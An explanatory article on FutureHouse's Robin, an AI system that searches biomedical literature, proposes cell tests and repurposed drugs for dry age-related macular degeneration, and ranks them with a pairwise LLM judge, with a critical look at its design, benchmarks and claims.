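# Robin, FutureHouse's AI system for proposing drugs and analysing the laboratory tests

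## What is Robin, and what was it asked to do?

Robin is an AI system for biomedical research that FutureHouse, a nonprofit laboratory in San Francisco, released in May 2025. A user names a disease, and Robin searches the scientific literature, proposes a laboratory test that models some part of the disease, and suggests existing drugs to try in that test. Scientists run the experiment and upload the measurements, which Robin analyses before proposing another round. FutureHouse tested Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration (dry AMD), a slow loss of central vision. The top candidate was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already prescribe for glaucoma.

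Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues described the system in *Robin* (2025), a preprint, meaning a paper posted before peer review. They present Robin as the first system to both generate new hypotheses and analyse new experimental data in one continuous workflow. Their abstract describes it as "fully automating the key intellectual steps of the scientific process" and, a sentence later, as "a semi-autonomous approach". The second description is safer to rely on, since people picked the disease and did all the laboratory work.

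### FutureHouse and Edison Scientific

Sam Rodriques and Andrew White founded FutureHouse in 2023, and most of its money comes from Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google. FutureHouse says it has between 10 and 20 staff and that its mission is to use "AI scientists" to speed up fundamental science that improves human health. It defines an AI scientist as a system that can take a scientific quest from a person, come up with hypotheses, conduct experiments, analyse the data and write the paper. Robin does not meet this definition because people ran its experiments. Tran reports in *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness* that, according to White, people also wrote the manuscript.

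The preprint's two first authors are Ali Ghareeb, an ophthalmologist at FutureHouse, and Benjamin Chang, who lists FutureHouse and the University of Oxford as his affiliations. When the work appeared in *Nature*, the listed affiliations also included Fordham University, according to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch.

On 5 November 2025 FutureHouse's founders launched Edison Scientific as a commercial spinout. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, Rodriques and White (2025) said they did this because senior executives at six of the ten largest drug companies had asked about the agents, and because they did not think philanthropic money should fund payment systems and customer support. Some staff moved to Edison. Rodriques and White said they would run both organisations for the time being, under controls against self-dealing. The Milken Institute's 2026 profile,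 *Samuel Rodriques*, still listed Rodriques as chief executive of both.

Edison also took over FutureHouse's public platform, and on the day of the launch it released Kosmos, which Rodriques and Hinks (2025), in *Kosmos*, called a major upgrade on Robin. In December the company raised $70 million from investors (Rodriques and White, 2025, *We Raised $70M to Accelerate Science*). FutureHouse remains a nonprofit and now describes its flagship programme as a fellowship that pairs early-career researchers with AI tools and academic advisers.

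When *Nature* published the Robin paper in 2026, some of Robin's builders were selling its successor. Ghareeb (2026) announced the publication on Edison's website, in *Robin*. This doesn't make the results wrong, but it makes outside assessments of them matter more, because most of what is known about the system comes from FutureHouse and Edison.

### Agents, and a laboratory in the loop

In this field, an agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) that is given a task and tools, such as a search engine or a notebook for running code, and chooses its own steps. When asked about a disease, an agent can search for papers, read them, run a narrower search based on what it found and then write an answer, whereas a plain chatbot answers from what it learned in training.

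FutureHouse had built several agents before Robin. It opened its platform to the public on 1 May 2025, according to MIT's *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, and renamed some older tools in the process. The literature tool PaperQA, for example, became Crow. *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin* (Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues, 2025) lists the full set. Crow, Falcon and Owl search and summarise literature, Phoenix plans chemical syntheses, and Finch analyses data. Robin uses Crow for short answers drawn from papers, Falcon for long reports and Finch for the laboratory results. It decides what to ask them and passes the output of one to the next.

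The other half of the design is a lab-in-the-loop cycle, in which AI proposes experiments, people run them, and the results shape the next proposals. A system that only reads papers can list plausible drugs, but it can't find out which of them have no effect on living cells. In the dry AMD project, a first round of drug tests pointed to a research compound, Y-27632. Robin then suggested an experiment to find out what that compound does inside the cell, and a second round of drug tests identified ripasudil.

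### Why look among old drugs?

Drug repurposing means finding a new medical use for an existing drug. According to *Put the Lab in the Loop*, developing a new drug in the United States takes more than a decade and costs over $1 billion. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves only about 50 a year. An existing drug, by contrast, already has a record of its effects on people, including harms.

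Ghareeb and colleagues also thought that AI which reads papers would suit the job because, in their account, the insight behind a repurposed drug has often been in print for years before anyone acted on it. Their main example is dabrafenib, a cancer drug that blocks BRAF, an enzyme that drives some tumours when its gene is mutated. Researchers understood that action well by 2010. Lahne and Gale had already reported in 2008 that damage to the inner ear switches on a signal, downstream of BRAF in a cell signalling pathway, that promotes the death of the hair cells on which hearing depends. Anyone who put the two findings together might have guessed that dabrafenib would protect hearing. It took about ten more years to discover this, through a screen that tested large numbers of compounds with no particular theory about any of them. The evidence that the preprint cites for the protection comes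 from mice.

The preprint also lists lags of 22 years for ketamine, an anaesthetic that turned out to relieve depression, 13 years for the schizophrenia drug KarXT, and 5 years for leucovorin, a form of folate that doctors have tried in autism. It argues that no specialist reads across all of medicine, while a language model has taken in text from many fields, and specialised literature systems can already beat people at retrieving and summarising papers. Ghareeb told Tran that Robin is "basically a cross-disciplinary expert in drug discovery".

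The argument is good, but it rests on successes picked out afterwards. For every success like dabrafenib, there are presumably many links between two literatures that look just as plausible on paper but fail in laboratory tests, and the preprint doesn't count them. How much an AI that reads the literature helps depends on the ratio of successes to failures, which is a strong reason to test its proposals in a laboratory.

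### Dry AMD and its treatments

Age-related macular degeneration damages the macula, the central part of the retina that people use to read and recognise faces. About 20 million Americans have it, Tran reported, and more than 80 per cent of cases are dry. In the wet form, abnormal blood vessels grow under the retina and leak. In the dry form, which lacks these vessels, fatty deposits (drusen) collect beneath the retina over years. In the late stage, called geographic atrophy, patches of retinal tissue die and leave a blind area that spreads.

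Most of those 20 million people are not close to blindness. Ghareeb and colleagues estimate that 1.5 million Americans have vision-threatening dry AMD and that 600,000 are legally blind from either kind of AMD. Forecasters expect the number who are legally blind to almost triple by 2050. Doctors in the United States diagnose about 160,000 new cases of geographic atrophy a year, according to Healio's *Latest data show progress of GA therapies in the pipeline* (2025).

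In 2023 the FDA approved the first two drugs for geographic atrophy, pegcetacoplan (Syfovre) and avacincaptad pegol (Izervay), according to the National Eye Institute's *Story of discovery* (2023). Doctors inject both into the eye, and both block part of the complement system, a branch of the immune system that can damage the body's own tissue. The drugs modestly slow the spread of the dead areas (lesions). In one of the two large trials behind pegcetacoplan's approval, monthly injections cut lesion growth by 21 per cent over 12 months compared with a sham procedure, according to Ophthalmology Management's *Rapid Developments in Geographic Atrophy*.

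In a study of ordinary clinical use, the injections slowed the loss of retinal tissue, but patients' sharpness of vision kept falling at about the same rate as before (Baranwal, 2026, *Pegcetacoplan Slows Geographic Atrophy Progression Without Visual Acuity Benefit*). Treatment also carries risks. Over two years of a trial of avacincaptad pegol, new abnormal blood vessels of the kind that define wet AMD appeared in 11.6 per cent of treated eyes and 9.0 per cent of sham-treated ones, according to ReachMD's *Avacincaptad Pegol Shows Two-Year Benefit in Geographic Atrophy* (2026). Eye doctors still disagree about whether to use the complement drugs. Two experts debated them at the American Academy of Ophthalmology's meeting in October 2026, and many in the audience then voted against using them for geographic atrophy at this time (Bonavitacola, 2026, *Using Complement Inhibitors in GA Comes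 With Pros and Cons*). The organisers judged the vote by applause, so it is only a rough measure of opinion in that room.

The FDA has cleared a light therapy, Valeda, for early and intermediate dry AMD. Patients have nine sessions over three to five weeks, repeated every four months. According to Ophthalmology Management, this adds up to 27 visits a year, which insurance does not cover. In the trial the magazine describes, five sham-treated eyes (10 per cent) had developed geographic atrophy by month 13, compared with one treated eye (1.1 per cent), a large difference but one based on only six cases.

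Vitamin and mineral supplements are cheaper. A late 2025 survey of the field in Retina Today cited an analysis of two long-running supplement studies, which found that the atrophy spread towards the centre of vision about 30 per cent more slowly in people who took the supplements. The researchers did this analysis after the fact, using data from trials with other aims.

None of these restores lost sight, but an implant called PRIMA partly does. Surgeons place a chip smaller than a contact lens under the retina, and a camera mounted on glasses projects an infrared image onto it. *Subretinal photovoltaic implant to restore vision in geographic atrophy due to AMD* (2025) reports on a European trial with 38 participants, an estimated 80 per cent of whom had a meaningful gain in visual acuity after a year. Nineteen participants had a total of 26 serious adverse events, most of them within two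 months of surgery. According to Foundation Fighting Blindness' *PRIMA retinal implant restores sight in patients with geographic atrophy from AMD* (2026), PRIMA is on sale in Europe and awaits a decision in the United States, and patients describe the restored field of view as quite narrow.

Tran's 2025 statement that dry AMD lacked an effective treatment was too strong if "effective" means slowing the damage, but about right if it means keeping people's sight. FutureHouse had picked a disease that still needed better treatments and had many in development. *Retina Pipeline 2026* (Kaiser, 2026) lists dozens of approved and experimental treatments for dry AMD under headings that range from complement inhibition to stem cells, but it has no heading for the process that Robin singled out.

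### The cells that clear the eye's waste

That process takes place in the retinal pigment epithelium (RPE), a single layer of cells directly behind the retina's light-sensing cells, the photoreceptors. Photoreceptors constantly renew themselves and shed their worn-out tips, which the RPE cells engulf and digest. This is called phagocytosis. If the RPE clears the tips too slowly, waste builds up in and beneath the layer. If RPE cells die, the photoreceptors that depend on them also die, and the resulting damage is visible as geographic atrophy.

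Robin proposed treating dry AMD by making RPE cells better at phagocytosis. Ghareeb and colleagues support this with earlier studies in which RPE phagocytosis weakened with normal ageing and weakened more markedly in people with AMD. These studies show only an association. Weak phagocytosis might help to cause the disease, or it might be another fault in cells that are already sick. In the second case, a drug could increase phagocytosis in a dish without improving anyone's eyesight. Experiments on cultured cells cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

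The drugs that did best in Robin's tests, Y-27632 and ripasudil, are inhibitors of ROCK (Rho kinase), an enzyme that controls the cell's internal skeleton. This skeleton is a mesh of protein filaments (actin) that holds the cell in shape and lets it move. To swallow a particle, a cell has to rearrange the actin to push its outer membrane up around the particle into a cup and then close the cup. ROCK tends to keep the mesh under tension. Blocking the enzyme loosens the mesh, and earlier laboratory work had shown that Y-27632 helps cells form the cup. Ripasudil was an attractive candidate for repurposing because it is an eye medicine, whereas Y-27632 is a laboratory chemical with no medical use.

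### From first idea to *Nature*

Rodriques and colleagues report that a small team took two and a half months to go from conceiving Robin to submitting the paper. That figure excludes the work on the agents. FutureHouse had already described the software underlying Crow and Falcon in a September 2024 paper.

The preprint appeared in May 2025, and FutureHouse announced the result on 20 May. Rodriques and colleagues promised to release the code, data and full agent trajectories (step-by-step records of each agent's runs) on 27 May. The code is now public on GitHub, with example trajectories.

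*Nature* published the peer-reviewed paper on 19 May 2026, alongside one on Co-Scientist, a comparable system from Google DeepMind. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), presents both systems as assistants to researchers and adds that any treatment they suggest would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. During peer review, the team changed some of the preprint's results and added new ones. The same measurement can therefore differ between the preprint and the *Nature* paper, so any number for Robin needs to be cited with its version.

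In both versions, one turn of the cycle goes like this:

1. A person enters the name of a disease, and Robin reads papers about it and proposes ten mechanisms that may cause it.
2. Robin drafts a laboratory test for each mechanism, ranks the tests and keeps the top one.
3. Robin proposes 30 drugs to try in that test and ranks them.
4. People choose drugs from the top of the list, run the experiment and upload the data.
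5. Finch analyses the data, and Robin uses the findings to suggest follow-up experiments and a new set of drugs.

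## How does Robin get from the name of a disease to a list of drugs?

Robin follows the same steps twice, first to choose a laboratory test and then to choose drugs to try in it. One language model writes search questions, Crow answers them from the literature, and the model turns the answers into proposals. Crow or Falcon then reports on each proposal, and a second language model ranks the proposals. The table shows the dry AMD run as Ghareeb and colleagues describe it in the preprint.

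| Step | Model or agent | Dry AMD run |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about the disease and read | o4-mini writes the questions, Crow answers | 151 papers |
| Propose mechanisms, each with a cell test | o4-mini | 10 proposals |
| Report on each test | Crow | 10 reports |
| Rank the tests | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | RPE phagocytosis test comes first |
| State a research goal | o4-mini | Find drugs that make RPE cells engulf more |
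| Ask about biology and treatments, and read | o4-mini writes the questions, Crow answers | About 400 papers |
| Propose drugs | o4-mini | 30 candidates |
| Report on each drug | Falcon | 30 reports |
| Rank the drugs | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Y-27632 among the top five |

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and OpenAI released o4-mini, a small reasoning model, in April 2025. The *Nature* version uses the same two models, according to Nature Asia (2026). Users of the public code can replace o4-mini with another model.

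### Choosing a test

The preprint includes the prompts (written instructions) for these steps, with blanks for the disease and the number of proposals. In the first, Ghareeb and colleagues ask o4-mini for search questions about the biochemistry of the disease and ways to model it in cells. Each question must be at least 30 words long, and none may be about a particular drug. The prompt describes the recipients as a 20-person scientific team, but the questions go to Crow.

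Once Crow has answered, o4-mini must write exactly ten proposals, each pairing a possible cause of the disease with a test in cultured cells. The instructions favour tests that are simple, give a quick result, resemble the real biology and directly measure something the cells do. Phagocytosis suits these criteria well because a scientist can give RPE cells something fluorescent to swallow and measure how brightly they glow a few hours later.

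The preference for speed may have affected the result more than it seems to. Some disease processes in dry AMD, such as the slow build-up of drusen, are hard to reproduce quickly in a dish. A slow process could matter just as much to patients as a fast one and still rank below it. The preprint doesn't report what would have ranked first without this preference, so we can't tell how much it mattered for dry AMD.

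Crow then writes a report on each of the ten tests, covering what the test models and measures, the biomedical evidence for it, any earlier use in drug discovery, and its strengths and weaknesses. In the evidence part of each report, Crow has to "make a compelling argument" that the process in question is central to the disease. A report written to argue this for phagocytosis may well underplay how weak the evidence for cause and effect is. As safeguards, the prompts also require Crow to list weaknesses at the end and Claude, as the judge, to disregard persuasive wording.

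Claude compares the reports in pairs, and Robin chooses the test with the best record. In the dry AMD run, Robin went ahead with only one of its ten proposals, which was to measure how much a drug increases phagocytosis, using flow cytometry (which measures cells one at a time as they pass a laser). It suggested using either RPE cells from patients or ARPE-19, a human RPE cell line that laboratories can buy.

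### From one test to 30 drugs

Next, o4-mini condenses the winning test into a short research goal, which goes into the prompt for the second round of searching. This round has twice as many questions as the first. Half are about existing and experimental treatments that bear on the goal, and half are about the biology of the disease. Ghareeb and colleagues tell o4-mini to look especially for four kinds of evidence:

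- that the drug's target helps to cause the disease
- that the drug works in patients' cells or in models close to the disease
- that the drug acts on its target in the way the theory requires
- that it is safe and can reach the right tissue.

Crow's answers drew on about 400 papers, and a single paper could be decisive. When the team looked into why Robin had proposed Y-27632, they found one paper in the search reporting that the compound had improved phagocytosis, the effect Robin was looking for, in sluggish RPE cells from human donors. For this candidate at least, Robin's contribution was to find that result and connect it to a test.

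For each of the 30 candidates, o4-mini writes the name of the compound, a hypothesis about how it would treat the disease at the level of molecules and cells, and the reasoning behind it. Falcon then investigates each candidate at length and reports where the compound came from, what doctors have used it for, whether anyone has tried it in this disease or a similar one, how it works, and what it should do in the chosen test. If the drug acts on a protein, Falcon also has to find evidence that the cells in the test make that protein, because the drug cannot work through a target that the cells lack.

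The compounds have to be commercially available, if possible with a catalogue number. That doesn't make them "therefore safety-tested", as *Put the Lab in the Loop* claims, because chemical suppliers sell many compounds that nobody has ever given to a patient. Y-27632 is one of these research chemicals. Another is KL001, which acts on the cell's daily clock. Robin proposed it too, and Rodriques and colleagues note that it had never been used in humans. The list of 30 therefore mixes medicines with laboratory chemicals, and only the medicines offer the head start that makes drug repurposing attractive.

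### Proposals that break the instructions

The five top-ranked candidates that people tested first were exendin-4 (a diabetes drug), fingolimod (a multiple sclerosis drug), MFGE8 (a protein that helps cells engulf debris), Y-27632, and a combination of AICAR and TUDCA. AICAR switches on an enzyme that senses when a cell is short of energy, and TUDCA is a bile acid.

The combination should not have been on the list. According to the published prompt, a candidate "must be a single agent, not a combination", and the rule appears twice. Ghareeb and colleagues don't explain the exception. Perhaps o4-mini ignored the rule, or the team added it after seeing proposals like this one. The rule is useful because if a pair of drugs works, the scientist still has to test each one alone to find out which was responsible.

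The prompts are even less strict about novelty. In the prompt for the second set of search questions, the team asks for compounds that are new to the disease and untested in it. The prompt that produces the candidates has no such rule. There, the team asks for novelty balanced with evidence, and most of the other criteria concern evidence: a well-supported target, data from relevant models or patients, and a clear mechanism. These aims conflict, because the drugs with the best evidence in a disease are usually the ones researchers have already tried in it. A natural compromise is a drug with a good record in a related disease, such as ripasudil, a glaucoma medicine that Robin proposed for another eye disease.

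The preprint also lists Robin's top ten candidates for each of ten other diseases, and several were already approved for the disease in question. Netarsudil, which the FDA approved for glaucoma in 2017, is first on the glaucoma list, and ripasudil is third. Resmetirom is first on the list for non-alcoholic steatohepatitis, a form of fatty liver disease, and the FDA approved it for that disease in March 2024. Omaveloxolone is second on the list for Friedreich's ataxia, an inherited nerve disease, and was approved for it in 2023.

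Some entries are duplicates, although the prompt requires them to be distinct. Elamipretide and SS-31 are two names for the same molecule, but both appear as separate candidates on the lists for Friedreich's ataxia and for sarcopenia, the loss of muscle with age. Nothing in the workflow merges such entries, so Falcon would have reported on the molecule twice. Ghareeb and colleagues say in their notes for users of the public code that they included the example runs for these ten diseases partly to show Robin's typical errors.

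An approved drug at the top of a list suggests that Robin can recognise a treatment that works, although o4-mini may simply have learned about the approval in training. But someone who wants new ideas has to go through the list and remove the old ones.

### How Crow and Falcon find and cite evidence

Crow and Falcon retrieve papers before they write, so they are less likely to make up facts and references than a language model that answers from memory. Both build on PaperQA2, which Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues described in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge* (2024). FutureHouse has changed its agents since then, but that paper remains the fullest account of the method.

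Suppose the question is whether blocking ROCK makes RPE cells engulf more. PaperQA2 would answer it roughly as follows:

1. The agent turns the question into keywords and sends them to services such as Semantic Scholar, a search engine for academic papers. By default it collects 12 papers per search, and it skips any whose full text it can't get.
2. Software cuts the papers into overlapping passages and converts each passage, and the question, into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It keeps the 30 passages whose numbers lie closest to those of the question.
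3. A language model reads each of these passages separately, summarises whatever bears on the question and scores its relevance out of ten.
4. If a passage scores eight or more, the agent can also collect papers that its source cites and papers that cite its source.
5. A language model writes the answer from the best summaries, usually 15 of them, and puts a citation after each claim. It may cite only those sources, and if they don't settle the question it has to say that it cannot answer.

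The agent can go back and repeat steps. If the first search finds little, for example, it can try other keywords.

Skarlinski and colleagues regard the third step as the main difference from similar tools, which usually paste the raw passages into the final prompt. Summaries are much shorter, so the system can consider far more text for each question. Accuracy fell significantly when the researchers removed this step, and was even lower when weaker models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, wrote the summaries. However, the model writing the answer never sees the papers themselves, so if a summary leaves out that an experiment used rat cells, the answer probably will too.

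For Robin, the agents could also search clinical trial reports and Open Targets, a public database that links genes, diseases and drugs.

### How good are the literature agents?

White, Rodriques and colleagues (2025), in *FutureHouse Platform*, called the agents "superintelligent" and said they had better precision than PhD-level researchers in literature searches. The 2024 paper's evidence for this kind of claim comes mainly from LitQA2, a set of 248 multiple-choice questions about findings that appear in the body of a recent biology paper but not in its abstract. Nine people who had or were working towards a PhD in biology or a related science each answered a share of the questions. They had about a week, could use any online tool and earned $3 to $12 a question, depending on how well they did.

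The superhuman result is that when PaperQA2 gave an answer, it was right 85.2 per cent of the time, compared with 73.8 per cent for the experts. But PaperQA2 declined to answer about 22 per cent of the questions, while the experts, judging by their scores, declined about 8 per cent. Over all questions, PaperQA2 got 66.0 per cent right and the experts 67.7 per cent, which isn't a significant difference. So PaperQA2 was more cautious than the experts but didn't find more correct answers. This caution helps Robin when Falcon checks a drug, but when Crow is looking for ideas, a missed paper can mean a missed drug that nobody will notice.

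Skarlinski and colleagues also had PaperQA2 write encyclopedia articles about human genes, and experts checked individual statements without knowing which came from PaperQA2 and which from Wikipedia. The cited source supported 86.1 per cent of PaperQA2's cited statements and 71.2 per cent of Wikipedia's. About one in seven of PaperQA2's cited statements therefore lacked proper support, and a long report on a drug could contain several.

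Crow and Falcon did respectably in an outside test, but a very simple agent scored higher. *AstaBench* (Bragg, D'Arcy and colleagues, 2025) compared research agents on a common set of tasks at the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that builds competing tools. On 75 LitQA2 questions, Crow got 72.0 per cent right and Falcon 74.7 per cent. The simple agent, which let a model call a standard paper-search tool in a loop, scored 80.0 per cent with OpenAI's o3 and 82.7 per cent with the newer GPT-5. With so few questions, the margins of error are around ten points, so the test doesn't prove that the simple agent is better, but it gives reason to doubt that Crow and Falcon had a large lead over a good general model with a search tool.

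Crow and Falcon did better at writing long answers to 100 computer science questions. Language models graded the answers, giving Crow 81.1 and Falcon 77.6, against 79.4 for OpenAI's Deep Research and about 88 for the institute's own best systems. Crow's answers cost 11 cents each, Falcon's 40 cents and Deep Research's $1.80. It is odd that Crow beat Falcon, since Falcon specialises in long reports, which Robin relies on to judge its drugs. But the ranking might be different in ophthalmology, which has little in common with computer science.

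Rankings of such tools depend heavily on the test. Nature Asia's Japanese press release *コンピューターサイエンス:人工知能を活用した科学文献のレビューの改善* (2026) reports that OpenScholar, an open-source rival, was 5.5 per cent ahead of PaperQA2 on correctness in an evaluation by OpenScholar's developers. But when Bragg and colleagues tested OpenScholar's public demo on the computer science questions, it scored 58.0, far behind Crow.

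Accounts also differ on which language models the agents use. Bragg and colleagues list two small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini and o3-mini, as the core of both Crow and Falcon, while Anthropic's *FutureHouse powers scientific discovery agents with Claude* describes Crow as using Claude to evaluate evidence. FutureHouse may have switched models between the two accounts, or used different models for different steps. Either way, a score for Crow applies only to the version tested.

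None of these tests involved dry AMD. The preprint cites the 2024 results as evidence that the literature agents perform at expert level, but it doesn't report a check of the reports that Crow and Falcon wrote for Robin, and *Put the Lab in the Loop* mentions none in its account of the *Nature* paper. It is therefore unclear how many of the claims in the 30 drug reports were supported by their citations. The laboratory tests would show if Falcon had overrated a drug, but a drug it had wrongly dismissed would not be tested.

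### From an agent to a fixed notebook

In the dry AMD project, Robin was itself an agent, a language model that had Crow, Falcon and the other steps as tools and decided which to use next. Ghareeb and colleagues noticed that it almost always used them in the same order, so they rewrote Robin as a Jupyter notebook, a document of code blocks that run one after another, to make it more stable and easier to use. They released the notebook version, but the results in the paper came from the agent.

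The change makes sense because letting a model choose its steps adds cost and a chance of error, for little gain if it nearly always follows the same ones. The notebook also saves the output of every step, including the literature reviews, the proposals and the result of each comparison, so a scientist can trace a drug on the final list back to the papers behind it. Users can change the number of questions, tests and drugs, and run the whole process again.

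Ghareeb and colleagues don't give a figure for "almost always", or compare the proposals from the versions before and after the switch. They publish the prompts for the individual steps but not the instructions for the agent that controlled them. Those instructions may have given the agent the order of the steps, or the agent may have worked out a sensible research plan by itself and stuck to it, which would be more impressive.

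Skarlinski and colleagues tried the same simplification on PaperQA2, with a version that always searched once, gathered evidence and then answered. It was significantly less accurate than the full agent, which they attributed to the full agent's ability to check how many relevant papers it had found and search again with other keywords. Choosing its own steps helped PaperQA2 because the right next step depended on what the last one had found, whereas the next step in Robin's overall plan is nearly always the same whatever the literature contains.

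The released Robin is still "multi-agent" because it uses several agents. Crow and Falcon choose their own steps when they search, and Finch does the same when it analyses data. But Robin as a whole no longer fits the definition of an agent, and much of the proposal stage consists of single requests to o4-mini or Claude with a fixed prompt. Code passes text from one agent to the next, and the agents don't discuss ideas or divide up the work among themselves, as the term "multi-agent" might suggest. Scripps AI Enablement's *Robin (FutureHouse)*, an entry in an outside catalogue of research tools, fairly accurately calls it a "multi-agent Jupyter notebook".

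Robin is autonomous in the sense that once someone has typed in the name of a disease, nobody has to intervene until the ranked list of drugs comes out. The mechanism, the test and the compounds all come from the models. But people at FutureHouse decided that Robin should look for a mechanism before a drug, that the test should be quick and simple, and that one test out of ten should go forward. They also decided what counts as good evidence. These are intellectual decisions about how to do research, and in the released version they are written into the code and the prompts. The notebook is therefore hard to reconcile with the claim by Rodriques and colleagues that the intellectual framework is "entirely AI-driven".

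The abstract of the *Nature* paper, as quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Robin (it's happening)* (2026), makes a narrower claim than the preprint's. It describes Robin as "fully automating both hypothesis generation and data analysis for experimental biology", where the preprint's abstract refers to "key intellectual steps". Both abstracts use the term "semi-autonomous".

The fixed order also limits what Robin can do when a run goes badly. A scientist who read 30 discouraging drug reports might conclude that phagocytosis was the wrong target and go back to the second-best test. The notebook has no step for going back, so it would rank the 30 drugs anyway, and the person reading the list would have to notice that none of them was any good.

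## How does Robin rank its proposals, and do experts agree with it?

People can test only a few of Robin's proposals, so its rankings largely determine which ones reach the laboratory. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produces these rankings by comparing the reports on two proposals at a time. A large language model (LLM) used this way is called an LLM judge. For each pair, Claude writes an analysis of both proposals, explains its preference, and then names a winner and a loser, with no option to declare a tie.

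### Why compare two at a time?

Comparing drugs in pairs only requires the model to pick the better one. If it scored each drug out of ten, a seven would have to mean the same thing for the first report as for the thirtieth, even though the model would read each report in a separate request, without seeing the others. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), which describes a system for generating research ideas, uses pairs for this reason and cites earlier studies in which language models agreed with people more closely when comparing than when scoring.

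Comparing two proposals directly can be only slightly more accurate than scoring them separately. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well language models predict which of two AI safety research proposals an experienced researcher prefers. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right 60 per cent of the time when it saw both proposals and 58 per cent when it scored them separately.

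Another weakness of judging proposals one at a time is that the result depends heavily on how strict the prompt is. In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,099 machine-learning proposals taken from conference papers, with the results removed, and asked whether each planned experiment could properly test its hypothesis. With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 74.0 per cent of the proposals whose methods reviewers had rated as weak. When the researchers told the models to reject anything that wasn't clearly strong, that figure fell to 19.9 per cent, but the share of good proposals they approved also fell, from 91.8 to 36.2 per cent.

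Making a judge choose between two drugs removes the need to decide how good a drug must be to pass, because a lenient judge is lenient to both. But the result is only relative, so the winner may still be a poor drug.

### From wins to a ranking

Robin compares its proposals in pairs and runs at most 300 comparisons. A list of n proposals contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 25 proposals is the most it can compare in full. Ten laboratory tests make 45 pairs, and Claude compares them all. Thirty drugs make 435 pairs, so Robin draws 300 of these at random. Each comparison involves two drugs, so each drug appears in 600 ÷ 30 = 20 comparisons on average, out of a possible 29, and most should appear in between 15 and 25. With 100 drugs there would be 4,950 pairs, and each drug would appear in only six comparisons on average.

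Counting wins would be unfair to a drug that happened to meet strong opponents. Robin therefore uses the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework* (2026) traces to work by Bradley and Terry in 1952 and Luce in 1959. The model gives every proposal a strength, s, which is a positive number. The probability that proposal i beats proposal j is

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j)

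A drug with strength 2 should therefore beat a drug with strength 1 two times out of three. The odds depend only on the ratio of the two strengths, so doubling every strength doesn't change them. Software finds the strengths that make the recorded wins and losses most likely, then sorts the proposals by strength.

Here is an example with three drugs and invented results. The judge compares A with B three times and B with C three times, but never A with C. A beats B twice, and B beats C twice. The strengths that fit best are 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C, because 4/(4 + 2) and 2/(2 + 1) both equal two thirds. The model then predicts that A would beat C with probability 4/(4 + 1), or 80 per cent. In the same way, Robin can rank 30 drugs without comparing 135 of the possible pairs.

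Now suppose the judge does compare A with C three times, and C wins twice. Each drug has then won three of its six comparisons, so the best-fitting strengths are all equal. A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, but a model with one strength per drug can't represent this circle and treats it as noise. The judge might still have had good reasons for these choices, for example if it decided one pair on evidence and another on safety.

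When every proposal is compared with every other once, the model gives the same order as a count of wins. It therefore affects only the order of the 30 drugs, not that of the ten tests. Ghareeb and colleagues don't report the strengths for the dry AMD drugs, so it is unclear how far the fifth-ranked drug, which people tested, was ahead of the sixth, which they didn't.

### What the judge looks for

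The team asked domain experts to compare pairs of Robin's drug proposals, then gave the results to Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, a Google model, which turned them into instructions for how Claude should rank drugs. Claude was not trained on the experts' choices, so their preferences affect its rankings only through this prompt.

According to these instructions, Claude is on a drug development committee and should choose the proposal most likely to succeed in the experiment and eventually become a viable therapy. It should apply five criteria, in this order:

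1. **Evidence.** Data from animals or patients count for a lot, especially in the same disease. Known failures count strongly against a drug.
2. **Mechanism.** The explanation should be clear and plausible, and the drug should act on a central cause of the disease.
3. **Safety.** Drugs with an established record in patients have a large advantage, provided there is a strong reason to use them in this disease.
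4. **Feasibility.** The experiment should be practical, and the drug should be able to reach the right tissue at a useful dose.
5. **Novelty.** A new idea is welcome, but not at the expense of strong evidence for a safer, more established one.

The order isn't strict, because the prompt also marks safety, but not mechanism, as "high priority". The overall goal combines two goals that can conflict. Y-27632, for example, had promising laboratory evidence but no record as a medicine, and Claude has no rule for weighing laboratory evidence against a record as a medicine.

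Putting evidence first and novelty last also helps to explain why already approved drugs topped some of Robin's lists for other diseases, since few proposals have better evidence behind them than a successful clinical trial.

Baig and colleagues' results offer some support for giving a judge written criteria instead of examples. Most models did better with criteria or examples than with neither, but adding examples to the criteria helped only some models. The models' explanations suggested that they often used the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher liked. Gemini could have made the same mistake when it read the experts' choices, or filled the gaps with standard advice about drug development. Ghareeb and colleagues don't compare Gemini's prompt with one written without the experts, so we can't tell how much the experts added.

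The experts compared only drugs. Claude ranks the proposed laboratory tests using a different prompt, which favours quick, simple tests, as o4-mini's prompt does, and doesn't mention expert preferences. The preprint reports no comparison of this ranking with experts' judgements, even though Robin used it to drop nine of its ten ideas for tackling dry AMD.

### How closely did the judge match the experts?

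On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten drugs were also in the experts' top ten. Ghareeb and colleagues say this is more than double what random selection would give, but they don't say how many candidates were ranked. If there were 30, a random top ten would contain an average of 10 × 10 / 30 = 3.3 of the experts' choices, which fits their statement. Random selection would then produce an overlap of seven or more only about once in 200 attempts, so the agreement with experts is almost certainly not due to chance.

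The measure only loosely fits how the team used the list. They tested only the top five in the first round, and the overlap between two top tens doesn't measure agreement on the order within them. Nearly three of the judge's ten were not among the experts' ten, and those could have ranked anywhere in the judge's ten, including the top five.

The second check was whether the judge would repeat its own decisions. When shown the same pair again, Claude chose the same drug 88 per cent of the time and the experts 61 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random choices. If all pairs are equally hard and each rater has a preferred drug in every pair, these rates imply that the experts picked their preferred drug about 73 per cent of the time and Claude about 94 per cent. Single expert choices were therefore very noisy, although a ranking built from many of them would be steadier.

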